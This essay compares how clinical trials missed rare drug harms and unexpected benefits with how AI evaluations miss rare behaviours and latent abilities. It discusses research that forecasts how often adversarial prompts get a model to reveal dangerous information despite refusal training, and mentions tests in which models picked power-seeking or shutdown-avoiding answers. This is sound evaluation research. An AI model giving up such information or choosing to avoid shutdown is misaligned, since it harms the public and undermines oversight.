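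Merck also sponsored a larger trial, VIGOR, to test whether rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems. Investigators randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* that patients on rofecoxib had ulcers, bleeding and similar problems at about half the rate of those on naproxen, 2.1 versus 4.5 per 100 patient-years. (A hundred patient-years could be 100 patients followed for a year or 200 followed for six months.) But 0.4% of the patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

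The article described this as a lower rate with naproxen rather than a higher rate with rofecoxib. That was plausible, because naproxen blocks COX-1, making blood platelets less likely to clump together, and so might have prevented heart attacks. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data couldn't show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or rofecoxib had caused them. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, and nobody had shown that it prevented any.

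Bombardier and colleagues also pointed out that 38% of the heart attacks occurred in the 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin to protect their hearts, given their medical history, but weren't. Among the other patients, the heart attack rates were 0.2% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result offers limited reassurance, because excluding more than a third of the heart attacks left very few to compare.

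Other trials seemed to support the theory that naproxen was protective. An analysis of 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients found no significant increase in risk with rofecoxib compared with a placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) puts the total observation time in that analysis at just over 14,000 patient-years, or only about half a year per patient. Pooling short trials helps, but it adds fewer heart attacks to the data than the number of patients suggests.

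An FDA advisory committee discussed the possible danger in February 2001. That August, the cardiologist Eric Topol and two colleagues published an analysis calling for a trial designed to measure heart risk, but nobody ran one. As Topol (2004) recounts in *Failing the Public Health*, Merck instead issued a press release about the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety" and promoted the view that naproxen protected the heart. In April 2002 the FDA had Merck add precautions about heart risks to the label.

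The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial in which Merck tested whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps. Investigators gave 2,586 people with a history of polyps either 25 mg a day or a placebo for up to three years. Unlike VIGOR, the trial had a placebo group. An independent committee checked reports of blood clots. Bresalier and colleagues counted 46 patients with a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clot-related event in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group, which gives the rates of 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years used in the example above. There were 21 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo, although 10 people died in each group. The investigators stopped treatment on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug the same day, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

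The trial was just large enough to show the doubling of risk convincingly. The difference between the groups was 20 patients, and by the square-root rule, chance would typically produce a difference of 8 or 9. With a quarter as many patients in the trial, the expected difference would have been 5 and the typical difference from chance about 4, so the same doubling of risk would probably not have been convincing.

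Small numbers also made it hard to tell when the danger began. In the first 18 months, 22 patients on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo had an event, and afterwards the counts were 24 and 6. Bresalier and colleagues concluded that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. But by their calculation, the early counts were compatible with anything from a 36% reduction in risk to slightly more than a doubling, so they were weak evidence that the first 18 months were safe. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed participants for longer and used a narrower list of events. It counted events in 59 people on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo. The relative risk stayed broadly the same over time, according to the news service HealthDay.

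### Whether the risk was visible earlier

Several groups have since asked whether the existing data could have revealed the danger before 2004. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, published that December, pooled the randomised trials. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, gives the totals as 52 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and 12 in the comparison groups. The relative risk was 2.93 compared with naproxen but only 1.04 compared with a placebo. That pattern fits the theory that naproxen was protective, but splitting only 64 heart attacks by type of comparison makes the estimates very imprecise.

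Joseph Ross and colleagues had access to more of Merck's data. They pooled all 30 of the company's placebo-controlled trials, published and unpublished, which ranged from 17 participants upward and had 20,152 in total (Medical Xpress, 2009). They counted deaths as well as heart attacks and other clot-related events. By December 2000, 21 of the trials had finished, and together they showed 2.18 times as many such events on rofecoxib as on placebo. The estimate fell to 1.35 when they added data up to June 2001, then rose slightly to 1.39 by April 2002 and 1.43 by September 2004, as HealthDay reported. Anyone who had pooled the data in late 2000 would have been right to worry, but would probably have overestimated the risk.

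*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, a 2005 study, used the medical records of about 1.4 million people in a Californian health plan who had taken painkillers of this kind. It compared 8,143 people who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar people who had not. The odds of such an event were 1.59 times as high with rofecoxib as with celecoxib, a similar drug, and 3.58 times as high with rofecoxib doses above 25 mg. Even in a study this large, the high-dose figure was based on only 18 people taking that dose, ten who had suffered an event and eight who had not. Naproxen gave no protection and was, if anything, associated with a small increase in risk.

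The same study estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. The calculation combined the number of prescriptions, the normal rate of heart disease, and the relative risks from the two big trials (about 5 for high doses and 2 for standard doses). The total may be too high, because the study's own estimate of the relative risk for standard doses was only 1.47. However, *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives a similar total of about 100,000 heart attacks.

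The number of deaths is much less certain. The latter article estimates about 10,000, but the Californian study cites a national figure that 44% of such cases are fatal, which would imply roughly 39,000 to 62,000. By either estimate, a risk that appeared as a difference of 20 patients in one trial caused thousands of deaths across the population.

Small samples were only part of the problem with rofecoxib. Topol blames both Merck and the FDA for failing to act on the warning signs, and *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that a 2002 analysis of VIGOR found a significant increase in serious clot-related events once it included previously unpublished data held by the FDA. But the small numbers made these failures easier, because when each trial had only a handful of heart attacks, people could defend the drug by attributing the excess to chance or to a protective effect of naproxen.

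### A thousand test prompts and a billion real ones

The rule of three also applies to AI models. If a developer tries 1,000 prompts and never sees a behaviour, it could still occur in up to about three responses per thousand. At that rate, a billion prompts from real users would produce about three million occurrences. A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses would not appear in 99.9% of such tests, but would occur about 1,000 times in the billion responses.

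The difference in scale between testing and use is much larger for language models than for drugs. A drug tested on 3,000 people might later be taken by a few million, about a thousand times as many. Test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while the most popular models receive billions a day.

The problem that concealed rofecoxib's harm is usually less serious for AI, since testers seldom need a control group to tell whether a model has succeeded. The same problem arises when testers measure how much a model helps people with something they can sometimes do unaided. If 50% of people succeed at a task without the model and 53% succeed with it, the difference could easily be statistically insignificant in a study with 1,000 people in each group.

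AI testers also have an advantage over doctors because they can send a model the same prompt as often as they like, while a doctor can give a patient a drug for the first time only once. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the responses will differ, and a prompt that fails on the first attempt may succeed on the four-hundredth.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

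In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted what a model would do over many more prompts than they had tested. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They started from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that any one response to it shows a given behaviour. This measure distinguishes a prompt that would produce the behaviour once in a thousand tries from one that would do so once in a billion, whereas a plain test would usually record both as failures.

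Suppose testers measure this probability for each of 1,000 prompts. Most of the values will be tiny, and the few largest matter most. The highest value tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually effective prompt. Jones and colleagues wanted to know how fast the highest value rises.

They converted each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

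A more effective prompt always has a higher score. The score also spreads out probabilities that would otherwise be crowded near zero. A probability of one in a million has a score of about −2.6, one in a thousand about −1.9, and one in two about 0.4.

The choice of score comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assumed that the scores follow one of them, the Gumbel distribution. They supported this assumption by analogy with the way language models improve predictably with more training, which is suggestive but doesn't prove it.

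If it does hold, there is a simple relationship among the highest scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is a negative number. Now let Q be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is the same as −log n, it follows that:

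Q = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper has log n − b in this last step, which is a sign error.) The researchers found a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then put in a much larger n, calculated Q, and converted it back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 scores above −2.6 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.0. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then adds 0.6 to the score that one of them exceeds.

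| Number of prompts | Score of the best prompt to expect | Its chance of success per try |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 10,000 | −1.4 | 1 in 58 |
| 100,000 | −0.8 | 1 in 9 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.2 | 3 in 10 |

If the testers had sampled each of their 1,000 prompts once, they would almost certainly have seen none of them work. But the forecast is that the most effective of a million such prompts will work about 30% of the time.

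Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 topics. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts on each topic. For most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the chance of one specific answer from the probabilities the tested model assigned to each word, which takes far less computation than sampling millions of responses. They used small subsets of the prompts to predict the highest probability in much larger ones.

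Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings, including tests of only 100 prompts, the share was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by far more than that. Most of the probabilities were so small that even a huge relative error made little absolute difference, but it would matter to a developer who wants to know whether a behaviour will occur ten times or ten thousand times.

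Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method, which fitted a line to the ten highest scores, underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time, so focusing on the most effective prompts helped a great deal.

The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and counted any response that contained a key piece of the information, however the model worded it. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave a model different standing instructions and forecast how likely it was to answer multiple-choice questions with options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Those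 forecasts were also good, but a model may behave differently outside a multiple-choice test.

All these forecasts depend on the test prompts being like a random sample of the prompts people will send. The researchers guaranteed this by drawing both sets of prompts from the same collection, but real users' prompts may differ from the test set. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt their prompts to what works and that people put models to new uses. Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on prompts from earlier real use, but no fitted line can account for a kind of prompt that nobody has thought of yet.

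The forecasts also extended over at most about three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 prompts to 90,000. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of prompts too. Forecasting that far from 1,000 prompts would mean extending a line based on ten points across six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight over that range.

The experiments mostly measured propensity rather than capability. The model generally had the information, and the experiments measured how often it would reveal it despite being trained to refuse. The same mathematics could in principle forecast how often a model will solve a very hard problem, but Jones and colleagues didn't test that.

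### When a rare success counts as an ability

Suppose two models each solve a certain hard problem once per million user prompts. With the first model, every prompt has the same one-in-a-million chance of success. With the second, one prompt in a million works every time and the rest never work. Over a billion prompts, each model will produce about 1,000 solutions. A test of 1,000 random prompts, each tried once, would be equally likely to miss the ability in either model.

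Repeating a successful prompt helps show whether the success came from a latent capability or from luck. If the prompt works every time, the model had a capability that stayed hidden only because few people write that prompt, and the person who found it can use it again and tell others about it. If the success was luck, the repeated prompt will almost certainly fail, and the person is no better off than before.

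Similarly, a drug that harms one user in 5,000 may carry a small risk for everybody, or it may be almost certain to harm the one person in 5,000 who has an unusual susceptibility. Doctors can't tell which from the number of cases in a trial, and they can seldom repeat the experiment on the same patient to find out.

Even a lucky success may reveal a usable ability if trying again is cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the rule of three implies that a user needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. That is 300 attempts when p is one in a hundred, and three million when p is one in a million. At a cent per attempt, three million attempts would cost $30,000, which is too much for most purposes but perhaps not for an important mathematical proof.

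The user also has to recognise the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against a set of tests, so the user can generate millions of attempts and discard the failures automatically. A very low success rate can then amount to a real capability. But if the question is which of many plausible treatments will cure a patient, a few correct answers among three million are useless, because the user can't tell which ones they are.

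A rare success is evidence of ability only if it happens more often than it would by guessing. A model that guesses a six-digit code once in a million attempts does no better than a random number generator. A correct proof several pages long is evidence of ability even if the model rarely produces one, because random text would almost never contain such a proof.

Jones and colleagues measured both kinds of rarity by forecasting the share of prompts that routinely produce a behaviour and the chance that it appears at least once when each of n prompts is run once. That chance could be high even when no individual prompt was likely to work. For a harmful behaviour, it may be all that matters, since a disastrous response does its damage whether or not anyone can repeat it. Anyone claiming that a model has an ability, though, should run the successful prompt again, and the rule of three can help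 them choose how many times. If 100 further attempts all fail, the prompt's success rate is probably below 3%.

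## Effects nobody was measuring or knew how to ask for

A larger trial makes it easier to detect only the effects that somebody records. Suppose 10,000 people take a new drug for high blood pressure, 100 of them also have a certain skin disease, and the drug cures it. A hundred cures would be easy to distinguish from chance. But if the trial records only blood pressure and strokes, nobody will count the cures, however many people take part.

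Besides measuring their endpoints, investigators ask about side effects, but this catches unexpected harms better than unexpected benefits. In one large trial of the heart drug propranolol, the investigators recorded every adverse change in a participant's condition, which would include a new rash but not the disappearance of an old one. An unexpected benefit is usually discovered only if a patient mentions it or a doctor happens to be looking.

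### Propranolol and haemangiomas

Propranolol is a beta blocker that doctors have prescribed for heart conditions since the mid-1960s. More than 40 years later, doctors in Bordeaux noticed that it shrinks infantile haemangiomas, blood vessel growths that appear in 3 to 10% of babies. Most haemangiomas grow for about five months and then slowly fade, but some block an eye or an airway or leave lasting disfigurement. Doctors at the time usually treated serious cases with corticosteroids.

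*Propranolol for Severe Hemangiomas of Infancy* (Léauté-Labrèze, Dumas de la Roque and colleagues, 2008) describes how doctors discovered propranolol's effect on haemangiomas. A child taking corticosteroids for a haemangioma on the nose developed a thickening of the heart muscle, and the doctors prescribed propranolol for it. The next day the haemangioma had turned from bright red to purple and softened. It kept improving after the child stopped the corticosteroids. A second child, with a haemangioma affecting the face and one arm, received propranolol because a scan showed that his heart was pumping too much blood. Within a week he could open an eye that the swelling had closed. The doctors then gave the drug to nine more children specifically for their haemangiomas, and in all 11 children the haemangiomas changed colour in the same way within a day.

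There was no control group, and haemangiomas eventually shrink by themselves. But they don't normally shrink overnight at the age when they grow fastest, so 11 cases were much more persuasive than they would have been for a disease that comes and goes. A follow-up, *Propranolol for severe infantile hemangiomas* (2009), reported on 32 children.

A proper trial took until 2015. *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Oral Propranolol in Infantile Hemangioma* (Léauté-Labrèze, Hoeger and colleagues, 2015) randomly assigned 460 babies to a placebo or one of four propranolol regimens. Treatment counted as a success if the haemangioma had completely or almost completely gone after 24 weeks, judged from photographs by people who did not know which treatment each baby had received. The best regimen, 3 mg per kilogram a day for six months, succeeded in 61 of 101 babies (60%), compared with 2 of 55 (4%)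 on placebo. NEJM Clinician noted that the FDA had by then approved the drug for this use.

The design of a test can matter a lot even when investigators know what they are looking for. In an interim analysis, 3 of 39 babies (8%) who took the same daily dose for only three months met the endpoint at 24 weeks, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) on placebo. If the investigators had tested only the three-month course and looked only at this endpoint, they might have concluded that propranolol didn't work.

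Propranolol's effect on infantile haemangiomas went undiscovered for four decades. The original heart trials could not have revealed it, because the adults in them had no infantile haemangiomas. But doctors had also given propranolol to babies with heart conditions long before 2008, and some of those babies must have had haemangiomas. Anyone who saw one fade could easily have thought it was doing so by itself, as most do. The Bordeaux doctors were treating the haemangioma as well as the heart, so they were watching both.

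### Amantadine and Parkinson's disease

Amantadine's effect on Parkinson's disease took much less time to discover. The FDA approved the drug in October 1966 for preventing influenza, according to *Drug reprofiling history and potential therapies against Parkinson's disease*. *Medical Management of Parkinson's Disease* recounts that in 1968 a 58-year-old woman with Parkinson's told her doctors that her symptoms had eased while she was taking it to avoid the flu. Researchers testing a flu drug count infections and have no reason to measure how well the participants walk. The woman could feel the difference without measurements because she had lived with the disease.

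Her doctor, Robert Schwab, and his colleagues gave amantadine to 163 patients with Parkinson's disease and published the results in 1969. About two-thirds improved. There was again no control group, and Parkinson's patients often feel better for a while on a placebo. Several groups therefore ran blinded trials, which *A Qualitative and Quantitative Evaluation of Amantadine* (Walker, Albers and colleagues, 1972) reviews. In one, 35 patients took amantadine for two weeks and a placebo for another two. Twenty-six preferred amantadine and 5 preferred the placebo. On amantadine, the patients walked 25 yards in 25 seconds on average instead of 29, a real but modest gain. Another trial, with 17 patients, found small improvements in some physical signs and no significant difference in disability.

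Walker's own trial, partly funded by the drug's manufacturer, gave 42 patients three weeks of amantadine and three weeks of a placebo. Amantadine seemed useful to 64% of them and the placebo to 21%. Patients also did significantly better on amantadine in 14 of 19 timed everyday tasks, such as putting on a shirt. Regulators accepted the new use in 1973, according to *Amantadine* (Danysz, Dekundy and colleagues, 2021).

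In 2001, Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed the six controlled trials and judged them insufficient to establish that the drug worked. Amantadine later proved useful for a different problem, the involuntary movements that the main Parkinson's drug, levodopa, can cause, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2017. The woman's observation led to a useful medicine, but the improvement in two-thirds of 163 patients was a poor guide to how useful it would be.

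The effect would have been hard to predict from what chemists knew about amantadine. By 1989, doctors had been prescribing the drug for Parkinson's disease for two decades without knowing how it helped. That year, researchers first reported one of its best-known actions in the brain, on a receptor for the chemical messenger glutamate. Danysz and colleagues argue that even this is probably not the main reason it works.

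### Why users find what makers miss

Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, has long studied people who improve other people's products or find new uses for them. The first part of his explanation is that every use of a product is a small experiment. A manufacturer can afford a few large trials, while doctors treat millions of patients, each with a different combination of illnesses, medicines and habits. The doctors would be treating these patients anyway, so the experiments cost almost nothing.

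Second, users know things the maker doesn't, such as which problems bother them and what the situation was like before they tried the product. Much of this knowledge is hard to pass on, partly because users don't know which details the maker would need. A user with a problem can often notice a solution more easily than a company can learn about every problem its product might solve. This may be why practising clinicians discovered 57% of the new uses in the 2006 count that von Hippel co-wrote.

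Botulinum toxin illustrates both parts. In the 1980s Jean Carruthers, an eye doctor in Vancouver, was injecting it to stop eyelid spasms. In 1987 a patient complained that Carruthers had not injected her between the eyebrows, because injections there gave her a "beautiful, untroubled expression". Carruthers mentioned this to her husband Alastair, a dermatologist who had no good treatment for patients who wanted to get rid of frown lines. The next day she injected their receptionist. The couple tell the story in *What you need to know about Botox from the Vancouver couple* (Maclean's).

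Alan Scott, who had pioneered the treatment of eye spasms and knew the drug best, had already seen that the toxin relaxed frown lines, but the effect didn't interest him. The patient's remark came two years before American regulators first approved the toxin in 1989, so the discovery was made during treatment but not strictly after approval.

Expert knowledge can even delay the acceptance of an effect. The Carrutherses noticed that the injections helped some patients with migraine, but they could not get their paper published for five years. Neurologists told them that the toxin did not act on what caused migraine. Scientists later found another mechanism, involving pain, and neurologists began giving the injections themselves.

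Propofol is an anaesthetic that hospitals began using in the 1980s. Morphine injected around the spine is good at relieving pain after surgery, but often causes severe itching. Anaesthetists regularly see this itching and have propofol available. In 1992 a Swiss group reported that a dose too small to put a patient to sleep relieved it. Later trials had conflicting results. One in 1998 found no benefit after caesarean sections, but a 2019 trial, *Sub-hypnotic dose of propofol as antiemetic prophylaxis attenuates intrathecal morphine-induced postoperative nausea*, found that propofol significantly reduced itching after caesareans. A drug company looking for a new anaesthetic would have had little reason to test whether it relieved itching.

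Von Hippel's explanation fits much better when an effect is quick and visible to somebody who cares about it. A haemangioma changed colour overnight, a woman with Parkinson's disease could move more easily, and a patient could see the change in her forehead in the mirror. If a drug slightly lowered the risk of dementia 20 years later, millions of patients could try it and none would notice that effect. Users also have to tell somebody what they notice, and the American clinicians whom von Hippel and colleagues surveyed typically put little effort into that, although it helped when they did.

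### Tests for abilities somebody has thought of

The tests that developers run before releasing an AI model also mostly measure abilities somebody has already thought of. A mathematics benchmark shows how well the model does mathematics, and a cyberattack evaluation shows how well it attacks computers. If the model can also work out who wrote an anonymous letter, neither test will show it, however many questions it includes.

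A second way testers can miss an ability is to measure the right thing but ask for it badly, because a language model's answer depends on the text that comes before it. This problem has no very close counterpart in medicine, where the wording of a prescription does not change how well a pill works. The four best-known cases of abilities that people publicised after a model's release are mixtures of these two problems, and in some of them the model's maker knew more than the public did.

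#### Step-by-step prompting

In June 2020, OpenAI gave outside users access to its language model GPT-3, which was known to be bad at arithmetic problems that a child could do. That summer, players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model did better on such problems if they had a character explain the solution one step at a time. Researchers did not thoroughly document the effect until 2022.

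In January of that year, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few examples with written-out reasoning before each question. This raised GPT-3's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 15.6% to 46.9%. In May, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples weren't necessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised the score of a recent version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on another set of arithmetic problems. The wording mattered, since starting with "Abrakadabra!" instead gave 15.5%.

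The reason is that a language model writes its answer a piece at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each piece. If it has to answer a five-step problem immediately, it must do all five steps at once. If it writes down the result of each step, it can read that result when working on the next. This takes more tokens, but no new knowledge of arithmetic.

To find this in 2020, a tester would have needed only the extra sentence, because the benchmarks already existed or were easy to write. Trying it would have taken almost no effort, but somebody had to think of it. However, the 2022 figures come from versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so they don't show how much the original model would have gained.

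OpenAI already knew that writing out the steps made a large difference to how well models solved math problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), its researchers trained models on written-out solutions. When they trained one of the smaller models to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. But almost nobody seems to have known that a user could get much of the benefit without any training, just by asking for the steps. Current models write out long reasoning by default, so users mostly no longer need to ask.

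#### Chess in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in September 2023. It was designed to continue a piece of text, whereas the models behind ChatGPT were designed to hold a conversation. Within days, the programmer Grant Slatton reported that it played chess at a rating of around 1800, the level of a strong club player. He had previously concluded that OpenAI's models could not play chess because the chat models he tried kept making illegal moves.

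Slatton gave the model the record of a game in standard notation and let it write the next move. The prompt resembled the beginning of one of the many game records on the internet. In *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), the computer scientist Mathieu Acher then ran a larger test against chess programs and estimated the model's rating at about 1750. The model made an illegal move in 16% of games, which no human player of that strength would do. But the chat models, including the generally more capable GPT-4, were much less reliable.

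A tester could have found this with a free chess program and the right prompt format. Asking a chat model "What is your next move?" was a reasonable test, but the result was misleading. The blogger Dynomight later made chat models play considerably better by having them repeat the whole game so far before choosing a move. Some of the difference between the models therefore came from how people prompted them. Training may also explain some of it, and that part would not count as a latent capability of the chat models.

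The model's skill at chess probably didn't come as a complete surprise to OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the company's researchers mention that GPT-4's training data included chess games in this notation, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher, so somebody had evidently selected them with some care. Users discovered an ability that OpenAI had at least made likely on purpose, though this doesn't prove that the company had measured how well gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played, or even that this model learned from the same games.

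#### Locating photographs with o3

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that could reason at length about an image and zoom in on parts of it. The next day, TechCrunch reported that users were giving it holiday photos and restaurant menus and asking where they came from. Later that month Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player, played o3 at GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where street photographs were taken. Over five rounds o3 won by roughly 23,000 points to 22,000, out of a possible 25,000. Patterson also put false coordinates in the image files to test whether o3 was relying on them, and it still got the locations right.

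Five rounds are too few to show which player was better, but they show that the model was good. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the model harder pictures, using a long prompt by the journalist Kelsey Piper. The model placed a picture of rocks in the right part of the Nepalese Himalayas but failed on a close-up of a lawn.

None of this was entirely new. Gwern's bibliography *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* (2023) includes a February 2025 study of how precisely such models can locate images and a post praising GPT-4.5 for the same ability. OpenAI had tested its first widely available image model for this ability in 2023. It warned of the risk to privacy in that model's safety document, but wrote that the model could usually identify no more than the city. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI did not discuss the issue in its safety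 report for o3.

Finding the improvement earlier would have required rerunning the 2023 test using a few hundred unpublished photographs with known locations, so that the model could not recall them. The problem was mainly that a known ability had become much stronger, rather than that nobody knew how to ask for it, and the public found out by playing with the model.

#### Identifying authors from their prose

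Piper also ran a private test on each new model. She pasted in about a thousand words of her unpublished writing and asked who the author was. The models usually gave a flattering wrong answer. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reported that on 17 April 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, she announced that a model had finally identified her.

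Piper describes her tests in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Given 125 words of a draft political column, Claude named her as the author, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Claude also recognised her in a school progress report and a film review, and needed about 500 words to recognise her in a fantasy novel. Both Claude and ChatGPT identified her from a college application essay written 15 years earlier. To rule out Claude getting her name from her account, she used a private mode, asked a friend to repeat the test on another computer, and sent the text through the programmers' interface, which bypasses the chat website, and Claude still named her.

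Patrick Stevens, who calls himself one of the internet's most minor personalities, got the same result the next day. As he describes in *Claude knows who you are* (2026), he first cleared his settings and told the model that it had already shown impressive skill at identifying people. It named him from two of his blog posts and from an edited version of the instructions he normally gives it. The blog posts are weaker evidence than Piper's drafts because they were already public. The journalist Megan McArdle, in an article quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), kept shortening her passages to find out how few words Claude needed to identify her. It needed 1,441 words of one piece and 1,132 of an unpublished science fiction novel, but only 124 of a eulogy for her mother. By July, Gwern's bibliography included several more such reports, one of them about the Fable models,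 the next generation of Claude.

These results are striking, but the testers mostly counted hits. Judging how good a model is at this also requires knowing how often it names the wrong person. Piper tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and Claude failed to identify them. In one case its wrong guesses included Piper, who was in the same chat group. She takes this as a sign that friends pick up each other's style, which is plausible. But a reader of her article suggested a more mundane explanation, that Claude might have learned that people who ask it to guess authors are often Kelsey Piper. If so, some of the hits on her own writing would be less impressive. The results for McArdle and Stevens show that Claude wasn't saying "Piper" every time, but a careful test would include hundreds of authors and report the errors too.

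A simple question would not have revealed this ability. When Stevens asked Claude what it knew about him, it said it knew nothing. With the college essay, Piper had to write a longer prompt because Claude was reluctant to identify a student. A tester could have mistaken that reluctance, which is a propensity, for inability. Claude's explanations did not help either, because it could apparently identify Piper without being able to describe how. It told her that one clue was that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts is true.

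The test needed unpublished texts by people who have published a lot, which a developer could get by asking a few hundred writers for old drafts. It is unclear whether Anthropic did anything like this before release, but it had reason to. Early users of GPT-4 had reported that a version without chatbot training recognised the engineer Eric Drexler from what he was writing. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, February 2026) reported high accuracy at identifying who wrote news articles, using a language model combined with statistics about style and a database. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, from the same month, cites a study on using AI agents to re-identify people in a dataset from Anthropic's own interviews. Re-identifying people this way is a different task from recognising someone's prose with no database or web search,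 but it raises the same worry about privacy.

#### How long the discoveries took

| Product and effect | Release | First noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propranolol for haemangiomas | Mid-1960s | Published in 2008 | Over 40 years |
| Amantadine for Parkinson's disease | October 1966 | 1968 | About 2 years |
| Step-by-step prompting of GPT-3 | June 2020 | Summer 2020 by players; January 2022 in a full study | Weeks; 19 months |
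| Chess in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | September 2023 | Days |
| Locating photographs with o3 | 16 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 1 day |
| Identifying authors with Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | Days |

The last three delays are short because people were already looking for these abilities. Slatton had tested earlier models on chess, people had used earlier models to work out where photographs were taken, and Piper had been running her test on every new release. Each new model was better than the last, or suited the test better, and somebody noticed almost at once. These cases show that users can publish a result before developers do, but they are weak evidence that abilities stay hidden for long.

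Step-by-step prompting is more worrying because researchers took a year and a half to establish the gain, even though it was very large and thousands of people were using GPT-3. The method was a new way of asking a familiar question. GPT-3 came out only in 2020, so it is too early to have seen a delay of 40 years.

### Getting a model to invent the tests

If people don't think of enough questions, a model could generate them instead. *Beyond Benchmarking* describes a method called automated capability discovery. One model acts as a scientist and invents a task. A second model, which may be another copy of the first, attempts it. A model then grades the attempt, and the scientist model uses the results so far to invent a different task. Repeating this many times produces a long, human-readable list of what the tested model can and cannot do.

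The researchers tried the method on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which were leading models in 2024. It revealed thousands of capabilities, more than one person would probably think of or have time to check, as well as some surprising failures. The researchers also asked people to judge the answers. For GPT-4o, the automatic grades matched the human ones with an F1 score of 0.9. This score combines how many of the answers the model marked as correct really were correct with how many of the correct answers it found, and a perfect score is 1.

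An F1 score of 0.9 is good enough for exploring but not for proving that an ability exists. If precision and recall were both 0.9, human judges would reject one in ten of the answers the model marked correct. In a list of 3,000 supposed abilities, that could mean 300 mistakes. The mistakes may also cluster in the hardest tasks, where a discovery would be most interesting, because a model that can't solve a problem may not recognise a wrong solution, so people would have to check the surprising entries.

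The method might have missed some of the four abilities above. It would probably have included chess as a topic, since any model could suggest it. But the scientist would most naturally have asked for a move in ordinary conversation, and a chat model would have answered badly, so the list might have included chess among the failures. Similarly, a scientist that invented a thousand arithmetic problems for GPT-3 without asking it to show its work would have measured the same weakness a thousand times. Inventing new tasks does not by itself produce new ways of asking, although a developer could tell the scientist to vary those too.

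Photographs and authorship present a different difficulty, because the scientist can't invent a real photograph of an unknown street and doesn't have Piper's unpublished drafts. It could use a passage it remembers, but the tested model might remember the same passage. Without outside material, the grader also can't know the right answer. Von Hippel's point about local knowledge applies here, because Piper's test depended on material that only she and a few friends had.

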